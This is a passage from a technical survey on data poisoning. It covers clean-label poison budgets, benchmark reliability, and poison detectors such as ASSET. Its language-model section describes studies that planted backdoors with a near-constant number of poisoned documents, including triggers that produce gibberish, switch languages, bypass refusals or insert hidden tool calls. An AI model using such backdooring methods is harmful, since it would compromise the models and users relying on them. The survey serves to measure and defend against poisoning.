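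An attacker who takes all the poisons from the base class can't poison more images than that class contains. If a dataset has $K$ classes of equal size and the attacker poisons a share $q$ of one class, the poisoned share of the whole dataset is $q/K$.

| Dataset | Classes | A tenth of one class | All of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

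Attacks with false labels don't have this ceiling, because the attacker can take images from any class and relabel them. Abad and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested defenses at several poison rates. The most common rates in the literature they surveyed were 1% and 5%, but a clean-label attacker can't reach 5% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, even poisoning a whole class fell short of 0.5%, the lowest rate they used for the other attacks.

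The ceiling also makes some budgets larger than they sound. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of ImageNet, which is about half of the base class, while their 1% of CIFAR-10 is only a tenth of a class. The ImageNet attacker therefore needs to control a larger share of the images a developer would collect for the class, despite the smaller percentage.

Some papers avoid the problem by reporting the share of the class instead. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) does this for two clean-label backdoors, SIG and CL. With 10% of the class poisoned, their success rates were only 48% and 2%, so the main tests poisoned 50% of the class. In a balanced dataset with ten classes, that is 5% of all images, so a reader who took the 50% as a share of the whole dataset would overestimate the amount of poison tenfold.

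To estimate how much of a class an attacker could realistically control, Schwarzschild and colleagues in 2021 searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs), and about 8 on average. The five largest sources together supplied between 20 and 36. They concluded that poisoning 25 of 250 images in a class is already a large budget.

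This small survey covers only one search engine, and its count of sources does not show whether an attacker could alter their images. An attacker might upload pictures to several large sites, or might be unable to change anything on the site that supplies the most images. Still, the survey suggests that experiments poisoning half of a class assume an unusually powerful attacker.

### A near-constant number of documents for language models

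Language models learn from text without class labels, so the class-size ceiling doesn't apply, but their training sets are so large that even a small percentage is a lot of text. Earlier work on poisoning during pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of general text, assumed attackers could control 0.1% of the data. For a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

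Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs grows with the dataset. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained three models at each poison count, 72 models in total.

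The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

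With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The percentage of poisoned data would therefore have been a poor guide to whether the attack worked. But the experiments tested no counts between 100 and 250, so the minimum number of documents needed could still differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5.

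In smaller experiments, they continued training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, to plant a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example was less effective when batches contained more of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. Starting from an early, middle or late point in the original training made little difference when the learning rate was the same.

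Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisons needed. Their fitted formula for the success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisons. To keep the success rate constant while $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, $k$ must rise by only

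$$\frac{\ln(\ln 100{,}000/\ln 1{,}000)}{\ln(1/0.86)}\approx 3.4$$

Such formulas are better evidence for slow growth than for exact numbers. The one fitted to GPT-3.5-turbo trained to switch languages gives 80% success at about 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the training setup. In the GPT-3.5-turbo tests with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered for Llama, where spreading the poisoned examples evenly through fine-tuning worked best. Placing them all at the beginning was mostly ineffective, since later clean training removed the backdoor. Placing them all at the end worked with 100 or more poisoned examples at a constant learning rate, but not when the learning rate fell towards zero.

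The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 161 fine-tuning runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. This supports counting examples instead of percentages, but the number needed is many times higher than in the GPT-3.5-turbo tests. The percentage still mattered for secrecy, because the backdoor stopped being hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones.

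The poisoned documents contain obvious gibberish or a sudden change of language, and the fine-tuning examples contain harmful answers, so a person reading them could notice the problem. None of these are clean-label image attacks, so we can't use the figure of 250 documents to estimate how many correctly labelled images an attacker needs. The experiments also measured success before realistic safety training. In a simplified version of that training, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor, and the Pythia backdoor almost disappeared.

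### When clean data dilute the poison

A simple calculation suggests why the count can matter in one setting and the percentage in another. In one epoch, every example contributes to one batch. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $B$ the batch size, $p$ the average push of a poison towards the attacker's goal, and $c$ the average push of a clean example away from it. If these pushes stay roughly constant, the total movement towards the goal is

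$$\frac{\eta}{B}\big(kp-(n-k)c\big)$$

When $c$ is close to zero, the number of poisons matters but the amount of clean data doesn't. This is plausible for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean text. When $c$ is larger, the attacker needs $k/(n-k)$ to exceed $c/p$, so the percentage of poisoned data matters. Clean images of the target's own class counteract a triggerless attack in this way, which is consistent with the feature collision results on frozen features.

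The calculation is too simple to predict exact thresholds. When $c$ is zero, it implies that the required number of poisons is inversely proportional to the learning rate, but a 16-fold change in learning rate in the GPT-3.5-turbo tests changed the number only 4.5-fold. Still, the calculation fits an exception that *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found in fine-tuning. The attack in that paper gives a model a general preference without needing a trigger, and 2,000 poisons in 5,000 examples worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000.

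### Does the poison rate affect larger models more?

A theory published in September 2026 seems at first to contradict the near-constant count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pre-trained five language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on data containing gibberish or text that switches to French. They measured how much the poison raised perplexity on clean text, compared with an otherwise identical clean model:

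$$\Delta(r)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(r)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,r^{a}$$

Here $r$ is the poisoned share of the tokens, $P$ is perplexity, and $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants. Both constants changed during training, and at the end of the planned training budget both were higher for larger models. In this experiment, a model's sensitivity to a given percentage of poisoned tokens therefore depended on its size and on how far training had progressed.

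The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, which is hard to explain with a smooth loss. If the clean model is at a smooth minimum, a small share of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to $r$, and the loss rises in proportion to $r^2$. Halder and colleagues prove that smooth models of this kind allow only whole-number exponents. They get fractional ones in a simplified regression model where rare examples carry much of the useful signal. Cutting off extreme examples limits the poison's influence but also loses some of that signal, and the best compromise depends on $r$. Applying this to language models requires further assumptions, which they leave as an open question.

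The two studies are compatible because they measure different kinds of damage. Souly and colleagues measured how a model behaves when the trigger is present, while Halder and colleagues measured how well it predicts ordinary text. A successful backdoor should barely affect predictions on ordinary text, so 250 documents could plant one without visibly changing $\Delta$. Halder and colleagues also used much higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and they warn that their law may not hold at very small rates. A percentage is a reasonable way to count poison that degrades a model's general quality, but for a language-model backdoor with a rare trigger, the number of poisoned examples is usually more informative.

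## What do standardized attack benchmarks fix, and how stable are their results?

A standardized benchmark gives every attack the same data, victim networks and poison budget, so that differences in score come from the attacks rather than the test setup. The main benchmark for clean-label poisoning comes from a 2021 study by Schwarzschild and colleagues. It makes comparisons fairer, but its rankings aren't stable. An attack that leads in one setting can be among the weakest in another, and many of the gaps between attacks are smaller than the sampling error.

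### The 2021 protocol

For each of 100 trials, a random draw with a fixed seed picks a target image and a set of base images that every attack must use. No pixel of a poison may change by more than 8/255. In a backdoor attack, the attacker may use any 5×5 patch as the trigger.

The attacker receives one pre-trained network, including its weights. In the transfer-learning tests, the victim freezes a network's feature layers and trains a new last layer on data that don't overlap with the pre-training data. The white-box test uses the feature layers the attacker was given. The black-box test uses two other architectures and averages their scores.

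| | CIFAR-10, transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | CIFAR-100 | None | First 100 classes | None |
| Images in the poisoned training set | 2,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Poisons | 25 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned share of the base class | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Attacker's network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | VGG16 |
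| Other victim architectures | VGG11, MobileNetV2 | VGG11, MobileNetV2 | ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 | None |
| Trials per network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |

All networks train with SGD, normalization, and random crops and flips, which also apply to the poisons. In the transfer tests, the last layer trains for 40 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01 that drops to 0.001 after epoch 30. Training from scratch takes 200 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150.

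TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so a budget of 250 poisons is half of the base class, while the CIFAR-10 budget is a tenth. But the TinyImageNet budgets are a smaller share of the whole training set, at 0.5% and 0.25%, compared with 1% on CIFAR-10.

### The order of attacks changes between columns

Schwarzschild and colleagues scored the four attacks from their earlier tests, plus Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack by Geiping and colleagues. The transfer tests exclude Witches' Brew because its original paper didn't cover transfer learning.

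| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
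| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Bullseye Polytope has the highest score in four of the six columns, but its CIFAR-10 score falls from 85% when the victim's feature layers are known to 8.5% when they are unknown, and to 2.3% when the victim learns its features from scratch. The hidden-trigger backdoor has the highest black-box score on CIFAR-10, but each score in that column has a standard error of about two points, which is too large to rank the five attacks reliably.

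Bullseye Polytope does much better against victims trained from scratch on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and the difference is too large to be chance. The larger share of poisoned images in the base class may explain it. The TinyImageNet victim is also a much weaker classifier, with about 59% clean accuracy, but that can't be enough on its own, because three of the other attacks never succeeded against it. It is less clear whether the ranking of Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew reverses between the two datasets. Witches' Brew does far better from scratch on CIFAR-10. Bullseye Polytope scores 12 points higher on TinyImageNet, but with 25 trials per attack, the standard error of that difference is about 14 points.

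The ranking of feature collision and convex polytope also depends on the dataset and the poison budget. Convex polytope is 11 points ahead in the white-box test on CIFAR-10 and 35 points behind on TinyImageNet. With 100 poisons instead of 25, feature collision would have led on CIFAR-10 by 59% to 38%.

The 26% for Witches' Brew is an average of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The attacker built the poisons on a ResNet-18, so the attacker knew the architecture of only one of the three victim models. With a different mix of these models, the average for the same poisons could have been anywhere from 8% to 45%.

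The lowest scores may not reflect any effect of poisoning. In the CIFAR-10 transfer setting, a clean ResNet-18 misclassifies about 20% of test images. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign a random target to the base class about 2% of the time without any poisons. The protocol doesn't require excluding such targets, so a score of 2% or 3% in this setting is little evidence that the poisons had any effect.

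### Conflicting scores

The study's main text and appendix give different results on the CIFAR-10 transfer tests for every attack except Bullseye Polytope.

| Attack | White-box, main text | White-box, appendix | Black-box, main text | Black-box, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 16% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 24% | 7% | 4.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 85% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
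| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 3% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 2% | 9.5% | 4% |

All eight scores that differ are higher in the main text, which suggests that something about the test changed between the two sets, although repeating the same test could produce gaps of this size for most of the attacks. The best black-box attack on CIFAR-10 is the hidden-trigger backdoor by the main text's scores but Bullseye Polytope by the appendix's. The main text's white-box scores are probably the intended ones, because they appear again in the study's experiment on dataset size.

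The from-scratch results contain a smaller error. The hidden-trigger backdoor scored 0%, 4% and 1% on the three networks, which averages 1.7%, not the reported 2.7%.

The benchmark's project page, by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, repeats the main text's CIFAR-10 scores but gives feature collision a black-box score of 32% on TinyImageNet, where the paper has 2% in both places. The 32% looks like a typing error. If it were right, feature collision would be by far the best black-box attack on that dataset. The page also lists VGG11 as the TinyImageNet network trained from scratch, where the paper lists VGG16.

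Researchers who want a place on the leaderboard must publish all 100 sets of poisons, so that others can check the score without making new ones. As of June 2026, the page listed only the six attacks from the paper, so later attacks such as Sleeper Agent had no official score.

### What a hundred trials can distinguish

The original CIFAR-10 test of the hidden-trigger backdoor had ten trials. If the true success rate is 69%, as in the 2021 baseline, the standard error is

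$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69\times0.31}{10}}\approx 0.146$$

or about 15 percentage points. With 100 trials it is 4.6 points. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from about 40% to 98% with ten trials, and from 60% to 78% with 100.

The formula is unreliable for success rates near 0% and 100%, where it gives a standard error close to zero. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore use the largest possible standard error, 5 percentage points for 100 trials, whenever there are fewer than five successes or failures. A score of zero from 25 trials is especially weak evidence, because an attack with a true success rate of 11% would fail in all 25 about one time in 20.

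Comparing two attacks is harder than measuring one, because both scores have errors. For convex polytope's 33% and feature collision's 22%, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.3 points if the trials were independent, so the 11-point gap would be less than two standard errors. But the benchmark uses the same targets for both attacks, which allows a more precise comparison. Let $b$ be the number of trials in which only the first attack succeeds, $c$ the number in which only the second does, and $N$ the number of trials. The standard error is then

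$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

If convex polytope succeeded on every target that feature collision did, plus 11 more, then $b=11$ and $c=0$, and the standard error would be only 3.1 points. The paper reports only totals, not results for each target, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence is.

Training several victims on the same poisons adds less information than it seems to. Suppose an experiment has $K$ targets and $m$ victims per target, and $p_t$ is the success rate for target $t$. Then

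$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_t)}{K}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_t(1-p_t)]}{Km}$$

Training more victims per target shrinks only the second term. In the extreme case where the attack always succeeds on half the targets and always fails on the other half, that term is zero. Ten targets then give a standard error of 16 percentage points however many victims the researcher trains, while 100 targets with one victim each give 5 points. Using many targets, as the benchmark does, is therefore a good use of limited computing.

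Each attacker in the transfer tests uses a single set of pre-trained weights, so the standard errors from these formulas don't measure how much the scores would change with another network of the same architecture.

### Class pairs and mirrored targets

Many early papers tested only one pair of classes. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reran the feature collision baseline with only airplanes as targets and frogs as base images, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 92% for random pairs. Convex polytope succeeded 83% of the time with frogs as targets and ships as base images, compared with 88% for random pairs.

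They describe success rates as highly dependent on the class pair, but these two tests are weak evidence for that, because the first gap is about 2.5 standard errors and the second only one. Xu and colleagues provide much better evidence, from 72,000 gradient-matching attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. With 100 ship images as targets, the average success rate ranged from 67% for the hardest intended class to 93% for the easiest. The range was 60% to 84% for birds and a narrower 92% to 99% for cats.

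A triggerless attack's success can also depend on the exact target image. Schwarzschild and colleagues built poisons for a target, then mirrored the target image before showing it to the victim model. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and convex polytope's fell from 88% to 40%. This sensitivity matters when the target is a physical object, such as a car that an attacker wants a camera system to misidentify, because the camera will never capture exactly the same image the attacker used to build the poisons.

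Mirroring is only a rough substitute for a new photograph. The victim networks in these tests had also been trained without augmentation. A network trained on mirrored images would probably give the target and its mirror image more similar features, so the attack might weaken less. An attacker can also prepare for this problem by building the poisons from several photographs of the object, as Chen, Dutta and colleagues did in their 2024 tests with photographs of cars.

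### Predicting which targets are easy to poison

Random targets give a fair average, but the average can hide large differences in how easily individual images are poisoned. Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict these differences without running an attack. They proposed that an image the network classifies correctly throughout training is hard to poison, while one whose prediction keeps changing is near a decision boundary and easy to push across it.

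They trained 100 networks on clean CIFAR-10 data for 40 epochs each and recorded every network's prediction for each test image after every epoch. The ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) of a target $x_t$ with true class $y_t$ is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\#\{(m,n):\ f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}}{MN}$$

Here $M$ is the number of networks, $N$ is the number of epochs, $f_{m,n}$ is the $m$-th network after epoch $n$, and # is the number of correct predictions. Gradient matching succeeded 22% of the time on a car image with an EPA of 0.9988 (about five errors in 4,000 predictions) and 90% of the time on one with an EPA of 0.68.

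Xu and colleagues then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For airplanes, the attack succeeded on 47% of the high-EPA images and 94% of the low-EPA ones. The average success rate for the first 100 airplanes in the test set was 79%, which does not predict the rate for either group well.

Low-EPA images are easier to attack even after excluding those that need no attack. Clean networks already gave the intended wrong label for 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and class. In one test, Xu and colleagues used only low-EPA airplanes that the clean network ended up classifying correctly with over 98% confidence. Poisoning made the network classify these as birds 91% of the time, compared with 47% for high-EPA airplanes. Final confidence was very high in both groups, so it can't be used instead of EPA to identify easy targets.

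The pattern holds for transfer learning, where all targets were images that every clean network finally classified correctly.

| Attack, CIFAR-10 transfer | High-EPA targets | Low-EPA targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

A larger budget doesn't remove the difference between easy and hard targets. In a small test with ten targets per group, increasing the poisons from 1% to 5% of the data raised success on the hard targets only from 64% to 73%. Attacks on the easy targets still succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%.

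EPA predicts attack success much less well for ordinary images than for extreme ones. For 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with gradient matching's success was −0.14, which explains about 2% of the variation, and its correlation with Bullseye Polytope's was −0.51. On TinyImageNet, EPA failed as a predictor, and gradient matching did worse on low-EPA targets than on high-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues think the networks hadn't learned that dataset well enough for their predictions during training to be informative.

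EPA also ignores which wrong class the attacker wants. For that, Xu and colleagues start from clean weights $w_c$, compute the gradient $g$ of the loss for the target with the attacker's label $y_p$, and find the smallest single step that changes the prediction:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\; f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta g)=y_p\}$$

A longer step should mean a harder attack. For eight of the ten true classes, the average $\delta$ was larger for the intended class with the lowest success rate than for the one with the highest. Cats and horses were the exceptions. Computing $\delta$ for all nine wrong classes takes about a second per image, while EPA requires training many networks.

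Xu and colleagues recommend reporting attack success on the hardest targets, which they consider the worst case. This is the worst case for an attacker who must change the prediction for one particular image, but the worst case for a defender is an attacker who can pick an easy target from many images. Reporting only the hard targets would understate the threat, so results for both hard and easy targets are more useful than either alone.

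Xu and colleagues' experiments also show that using the benchmark's attacks doesn't guarantee comparable scores. Gradient matching scored 79% on airplanes, well above the 45% that Schwarzschild and colleagues report for ResNet-18 with the same share of poisons. But Xu and colleagues trained for 40 epochs instead of 200 and used targets from one class, and other settings may have differed too.

### BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo

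Two larger benchmarks cover backdoors, but clean-label attacks are a small part of one and absent from the other.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides common code for 20 attacks and 32 defenses. It classifies five of the attacks as label-consistent (clean-label): the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues, SIG, CTRL, ReFool and Marksman. Marksman's classification is doubtful, because the text lists it among the attacks that change labels. An earlier version (Wu and colleagues, January 2024) had 16 attacks, including the other four. The clean-label part of the benchmark therefore grew by at most one attack when the total rose from 16 to 20.

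The main evaluation pairs 12 attacks with 16 defenses across four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs) and four architectures, including a vision transformer. The poisons make up 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Wu and colleagues report results for 11,492 combinations of attack, defense and setting, about three quarters of the 15,360 in the full grid.

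Clean-label attacks can't reach the higher poisoning rates on datasets with many classes, because all their poisons come from one class. On TinyImageNet, for example, they can't exceed 0.5%.

BackdoorBench combines a defense's effects on attack success and clean accuracy into one score, the defense effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}})+1}{2}$$

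Each $\Delta$ is the drop the defense causes. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5, while one that cuts the ASR from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 5 points scores 0.925. But if the ASR is only 10% before the defense, even a perfect defense can't score above 0.55. A low DER may therefore mean that the attack was weak, especially with clean-label attacks at low poison rates.

Wu and colleagues note that an attack's success often varies a lot between repeated runs, because each run poisons a different random set of images. They compared random selection with three other ways of choosing the images, using four attacks with false labels. The selection method mattered when 1% of the data were poisoned but made little difference at 10%. Results may therefore be least stable at low poison rates, which are the realistic rates for clean-label attacks.

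*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier platform with eight attacks and 14 defenses. In its setting, the attacker supplies a pre-trained network that already contains a backdoor. The victim never sees the poisoned data, so it doesn't matter whether the labels look correct, and the platform doesn't test clean-label poisoning. It also leaves out defenses that remove poisons from a training set.

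Its attack scores don't apply to data poisoning either. An attacker who trains the network can put triggered images in every batch, but one who only supplies data can't control the batches. For BadNets, Pang and colleagues measured 72% success when triggered images were added to each batch and 59% when the same share was mixed into the dataset at random.

TrojanZoo's rankings also depend on the setup. With a fully visible 3×3 trigger and ImageNet data throughout, BadNets had the lowest success rate of five attacks, at 90%, while the others reached 95% to 98%. When the victim reused the ImageNet network for CIFAR-10, BadNets still succeeded 77% of the time, but the other four succeeded only 10% to 27% of the time. Pang and colleagues suggest that the stronger attacks fit the original data too closely to transfer well.

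A fixed protocol can't cover every way developers train or attackers prepare. The 2021 transfer tests always freeze the feature layers, so they don't measure how well attacks work against victims who fine-tune the whole network. Their only data augmentations are flips and crops, although CutMix can weaken some attacks much more. The attacker builds poisons on one given network, even when an ensemble or a different surrogate would transfer better. And because the 100 sets of targets and base images are public, researchers could tune a new attack to them and get a score it wouldn't reach on new images.

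## Do methods that find poisoned examples in a dataset work across training settings?

Most detectors that work in one training setting fail in another. In 2023, Pan and colleagues tested seven detectors across 56 attack settings and found that their success varied with the attack, the number of poisons and the mode of training. Pan and colleagues' own detector, ASSET, caught most of the poisons in every setting, but it performed less consistently in later tests by others.

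Each detector scores the training examples and flags the suspicious ones. Methods that inspect a trained model for a backdoor don't have to identify the examples that caused it.

### How the detectors score examples

Five widely used detectors begin by training a network on the suspect data, but they measure different things.

Spectral signatures looks at the network's features. For each class, it finds the direction $v$ along which the features vary most, then scores each image by its squared distance from the class average $\mu$ along that direction:

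$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(f(x_i)-\mu)\big)^2$$

This works if the poisons form a separate group large enough to determine $v$. If a share $q$ of the class is poisoned, and the average features of the poisons and the clean images differ by $\Delta$, the gap adds $q(1-q)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance. This increase has to stand out from the natural variation within the class. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.09 when 10% of the class is poisoned but only 0.005 when 0.5% is, so the smaller group would have to be about four times as far from the clean images to stand out equally.

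Very large groups of poisons cause a different problem. The clean images lie at an average distance of $q\|\Delta\|$ from $\mu$ and the poisons at $(1-q)\|\Delta\|$. If half the class is poisoned, these distances are equal and the score can't separate clean images from poisons.

Activation clustering also uses features. It splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious, so it too works only if the poisons form a distinct group.

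STRIP overlays each image with other images and checks whether the network's prediction changes. With $N$ overlays, and $p_{n,c}$ as the predicted probability of class $c$ under overlay $n$, it computes the average entropy:

$$H_i=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log p_{n,c}$$

The overlays make an ordinary image hard to recognise, which raises the entropy of the model's predictions. A strong trigger keeps forcing the same prediction despite the overlays, so low entropy suggests that an image is poisoned. The method assumes that poisoned images contain such a trigger, but Sleeper Agent's don't.

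*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, describes two detectors that also use a network's outputs instead of its features. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) flags the examples with the lowest loss early in training, because it assumes that a network learns a trigger faster than it learns what birds or trucks look like. Confusion training (CT) adds a small set of trusted images with random labels, which stop the network from learning the natural content of each class. Any training images that the network still assigns to their given labels therefore probably contain a trigger. CT assumes that the network can learn the trigger separately from that content.

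The other two detectors in the 2023 comparison are Spectre, which adds robust statistics to spectral signatures, and Beatrix, which examines correlations between features.

### Narcissus makes the trigger resemble the class

Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor that breaks several of these assumptions. Older attacks choose an arbitrary trigger and need many poisons to associate it with the base class. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, instead computed a trigger that makes images of the base class look even more typical of it:

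$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{x\in D_{y^*}}L\big(h_s(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $D_{y^*}$ is a set of images from the base class $y^*$, $h_s$ is a surrogate model, and $L$ is its loss. The attacker trains the surrogate on a different public dataset and fine-tunes it for five epochs on the base-class images, so they need no images from the victim's other classes. They then optimize one pattern over 1,000 steps, add it to a few training images, and triple its strength at test time.

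Narcissus succeeded 97% of the time against ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch with crops and flips, using 25 poisoned bird images among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and $\varepsilon = 16/255$. No other clean-label attack exceeded 6% with that budget. Across nine combinations of surrogate and victim architecture, Narcissus succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time.

The same properties should make the poisons hard to find. The network treats a poisoned bird as an especially typical bird, so poisoned birds are unlikely to form a separate group. If random labels stop the network from learning bird features, they probably also stop it from learning the trigger.

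### ASSET trains a network in two opposite directions

ASSET comes largely from the same research group as Narcissus. Instead of hoping that poisons will stand out in an ordinary network, it trains a separate network to make them stand out. The developer needs a small set of trusted images, $D_t$, which can be unlabelled. For an image with class scores $z_1,\dots,z_k$ and average score $\bar z$, let

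$$V_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\big(z_c(x)-\bar z(x)\big)^2$$

This variance is low when the network favours no class. In its simplest form, ASSET solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}V_\theta(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}V_\theta(x)$$

where $D$ is the suspect dataset. The network alternates between a step that lowers the variance on trusted images and a step that raises it on suspect ones. For clean images in $D$, the two steps roughly cancel, because those images resemble the trusted set. Poisons are affected mainly by the second step and end up with high variance. When labels are available, the second step raises the ordinary prediction error instead.

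This version works poorly when poisons are rare, because a batch may contain almost none and the clean images then dominate the second step. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that passes only the most suspicious images to the second step. To find them, it trains a small two-layer network to distinguish trusted images from the current suspect batch, using features from a model trained on the suspect data. When BadNets poisons made up 5% of CIFAR-10, the inner loop raised the share that ASSET caught from 39% to 99.5%.

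To choose a threshold, ASSET sets aside the half of the images with the highest losses, fits a normal distribution to the rest, and flags images that are very unlikely under that distribution. The developer doesn't need to know how many images are poisoned, but it must be less than half.

### The same attacks under different training modes

Pan and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks and 1,000 trusted images. They tested only backdoor attacks, so the results don't apply directly to triggerless attacks. Across seven attacks on networks trained from scratch, their detector, ASSET, had an average true positive rate of 96%, while the averages for earlier detectors ranged from 40% for STRIP to 84% for CT.

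Their published counts also allow a comparison across training modes. The first four columns below cover BadNets and the blended trigger, both with false labels and 20% of the data poisoned. The last two cover Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor, with 1% of the data poisoned in the from-scratch test and 5% in the fine-tuning test.

| True positive rate | BadNets, from scratch | BadNets, full fine-tuning | Blended, from scratch | Blended, last layer | Sleeper Agent, from scratch | Sleeper Agent, full fine-tuning |
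|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 91.8% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 11.6% | 87.6% | 39.2% |
| Spectre | 98.3% | 85.1% | 99.7% | 68.5% | 99.4% | 53.6% |
| Beatrix | 98.9% | 64.4% | 99.7% | 13.1% | 69.8% | 66.8% |
| Activation clustering | 89.1% | 21.6% | 96.9% | 0.6% | 75.6% | 57.2% |
| ABL | 54.1% | 59.8% | 50.4% | 49.3% | 73.4% | 48.4% |
| STRIP | 96.7% | 92.3% | 83.3% | 67.1% | 63.4% | 25.6% |
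| CT | 99.8% | 94.6% | 63.4% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 78.0% |
| ASSET | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 95.2% |

The blended attack gives the clearest evidence that training mode matters. Activation clustering caught 97% of its poisons when the network was trained from scratch, but almost none when only the last layer was fine-tuned. The fine-tuning set was also much smaller, about 5,000 images, but had the same share of poisons.

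Pan and colleagues attribute the drop to greater overlap between clean and poisoned images after transfer learning, which they show in plots. As with the clean-label backdoor, feature layers trained only on clean images may respond weakly to the trigger. The backdoor still worked, probably because the last layer can learn to use any feature that predicts the label, even a weak one, while a detector such as spectral signatures relies on the largest variation in the features.

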